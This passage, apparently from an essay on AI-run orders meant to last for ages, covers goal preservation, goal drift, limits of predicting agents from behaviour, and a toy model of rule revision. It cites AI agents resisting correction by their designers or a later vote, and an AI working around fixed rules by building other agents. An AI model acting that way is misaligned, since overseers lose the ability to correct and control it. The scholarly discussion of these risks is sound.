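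Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to pursue any goal it has. This is a serious objection to predicting that every superintelligence would guard its goals. It matters less to a founder, who only needs to be able to build an AI that judges changes by its present goals.

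An AI that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a badly written utility function. If a faulty revision altered an order's ends, its AI would then defend the altered ends just as carefully. To recover the original ends, the order would have to restart a judge stored before the revision. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

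### Goals that an AI has learned

The theorem assumes that the utility function is a separate part that stays the same while the agent learns. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that future AI systems may not work like this. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI systems do the same, any update to an AI's beliefs risks changing its values.

Whether an order's ends can be separated from its knowledge matters most when the order revises its rules. If the ends were stored separately, the order could copy them unchanged into every new system and use error correction to revise its means. But if the ends are mixed up with knowledge about granaries, signatures and elections, a shock that makes much of that knowledge obsolete also requires retraining the parts of the system that hold the ends.

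Present AI agents sometimes treat a means as an end. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes search agents that keep looking for evidence on a topic after finding what they need. In teams of agents, an agent assigned to check answers may reject ones that already meet the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that an agent might mistake an intermediate goal for its main one. These are faults of today's language models in short tasks, so they are weak evidence about a carefully built order. Still, it is easy to imagine an inspectorate that kept closing factories long after the weapon it was looking for had become impossible to make.

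Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that most of an order's AI systems would not need to understand its ends fully. A central group of judges would interpret the ends, and the other systems would only have to want to follow that interpretation, which is easier for supervisors to check. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. That is a reasonable judgement about routine work, but the judges themselves would have to decide how to rewrite basic rules after a novel shock, and a discovery may have blurred the concepts they rely on.

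### Ends that are procedures

Some ends are outcomes, such as keeping plutonium out of private hands, and the order can change everything it does to achieve them. Others are ways of doing things. If the end is that people always make collective decisions democratically, some rules are still means, such as those on whether voters use paper or computers. But equal votes and the duty of losers to leave office are part of democracy itself, so replacing them would change the end.

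It also matters who chooses the new rules. If AI systems rewrote the electoral law after each shock, the people would no longer be deciding how to govern themselves, even if every new law was excellent. If the people had to approve each change, the order would need a working vote during the shock, and the rules for that vote would have to be fixed beforehand. MacAskill's example of a dominant power that locks in a whole constitution leaves even less room for revision, because the rules are then the end and the AI can revise only how it enforces them.

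A founder could try to list which rules are means, but people disagree about this, as Portugal's founders and a later parliament did over collective ownership. A presidential term limit, for example, could be a means of preventing dictatorship or part of what the founders meant by a republic. Anyone with the authority to classify it as a means can abolish it without appearing to change the ends.

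### Testing an AI before the shock

Before trusting an AI to rewrite the rules, a founder would want to know how it would rewrite them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated limits on what an observer can learn about this from the AI's past behaviour, even if the AI is competent and the observer knows its goal.

Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned from ordinary patients that the first gives a good outcome 40% of the time and the second 60%. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The researchers construct two models of the disease that agree exactly about ordinary patients but differ about the new ones. In one model, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, while in the other,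 the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and the doctors can't tell which from its record.

An observer can sometimes use the AI's past behaviour to rule out certain decisions, and watching it in more environments helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the AI knows only that part of its environment has changed, and not how. The same is true if the AI has learned a substitute for the intended goal and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. Even a perfect record in familiar crises would therefore be weak evidence of how the AI would act in an unfamiliar one.

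These limits apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution willing to commit the resources could probably build AI systems whose internal workings are highly transparent. Inspectors might then discover which model of the disease the AI holds. But they could not inspect a belief that the AI would form only after learning something new from the shock.

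### A toy model of revision

A simple calculation shows when the power to revise is worth having. All the numbers are invented. Suppose shocks that require a change of basic rules arrive at an average rate of *s* per year. A rigid order never changes its rules, and each such shock destroys it with probability *q*. A revisable order survives every shock by changing its rules, but each revision has a probability *p* of losing its ends. There is also a probability *m* per year that somebody misuses the power of revision to change the ends, whether or not a shock has occurred. Ignoring all other dangers, the yearly hazard rates are

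rigid: *sq*  revisable: *sp* + *m*.

Revision makes the order last longer only if *sp* + *m* is less than *sq*. In the table, *q* is 50%, *p* is 1% and *m* is 1 in 100,000, and only the frequency of shocks varies.

| Shocks that require a rule change | Time the rigid order has an even chance of lasting | Time the revisable order has an even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| One every 1,000 years | 1,400 years | 35,000 years |
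| One every 100,000 years | 140,000 years | 69,000 years |

The revisable order lasts 25 times as long as the rigid one when shocks are frequent, but only half as long when they are rare, because the risk of misuse continues through the quiet years. The two last equally long at about one shock every 49,000 years. A founder who provides large reserves and writes broad rules makes such shocks rarer and so weakens the case for allowing revision.

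Neither order is close to lasting a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, *sp* + *m* must be no more than about 7 in 10 million per year. With one shock every 1,000 years and the risk divided equally between the two terms, *p* must be at most 1 in 2,900 and *m* at most 1 in 2.9 million per year. For a 90% chance, the limits are about 1 in 19,000 for *p* and 1 in 19 million per year for *m*.

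A well-designed order might meet these limits, but this would be hard to confirm. By the rule of three, confirming the limits for an even chance from experience would take about 8,700 revisions without losing the ends, and 8.7 million years without misuse. The order could test revisions much faster in simulation, but only for shocks that somebody had thought to simulate.

The model leaves out two possibilities that could change the comparison. The risk per revision might fall as the order gained experience, much as leaders become more secure over time in MacAskill's concept of lock-in escape velocity. But novel shocks may have little in common, so surviving one may not prepare the order for the next. The ends could also erode gradually instead of disappearing at once. If each revision preserved 99.9% of what the founders wanted, about 37% would remain after a thousand revisions.

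The rigid order may also be less safe than it looks. Omohundro expects a capable AI to treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do what it is not allowed to do. If he is right, an AI that cared about an order's ends might work around fixed rules that got in the way, and the rigid order would have a misuse rate too.

### Three kinds of permanence

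An order could be permanent in its rules, in its ends, or only in its procedure for changing its ends.

| What is permanent | What may change | Example | How a novel shock could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic rules | Ordinary laws and plans | A constitution that nobody may amend | The rules forbid every adequate remedy |
| The ends | Any rule or institution | A weapons ban with changing methods of enforcement | A revision alters the ends |
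| A procedure for changing the ends | The ends, if the procedure approves | A society that votes on its own goals | The shock disables the procedure or lets somebody capture it |

The toy model does not rule out an order that fixes its ends and leaves every means open, but a founder who defends such an order has given up the stronger claim that it is change-proof.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose an order that is stable against everything except endorsed change, such as change through voting or moral reflection. This order also gives up permanent ends, but it can still count as lock-in under their definition, which applies to one feature of the future at a time. Suppose founding the order raises the chance that people will still be voting on their goals in a million years from 10% to 95%. Voting is then locked in, although what people will vote for may be as uncertain as before. The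 ends might become predictable too if careful reflection led nearly everyone to the same values, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rule out.

*AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this definition with an older one by Toby Ord, which says that lock-in makes key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. By Ord's definition, goals are not locked in if voters are still free to replace them, however unlikely they are to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash founder who makes his current opinions permanent from a thoughtful society that has stopped changing its mind but still could.

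Part of the argument from novel shocks does not apply to an order with a permanent procedure, because a vote that changes the ends is no longer a failure. But the procedure consists of rules about who may vote and who counts the votes, and a shock can make those rules unworkable. In the toy model, *p* would become the chance that a revision damages the procedure, and *m* the chance that somebody captures it. The limits for lasting a million years would stay the same.

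The AI systems that ran such an order would have to value the procedure rather than its latest result. An AI that had adopted the result of one vote as a permanent goal would have reason to resist the next vote, just as Everitt's realistic agent resists correction. The founders would also have to decide whether the AI should obey a vote to end voting. If it obeyed, the people could lawfully end the procedure. If it refused, the order would have an eternity clause after all, and would have to protect that clause from reinterpretation.
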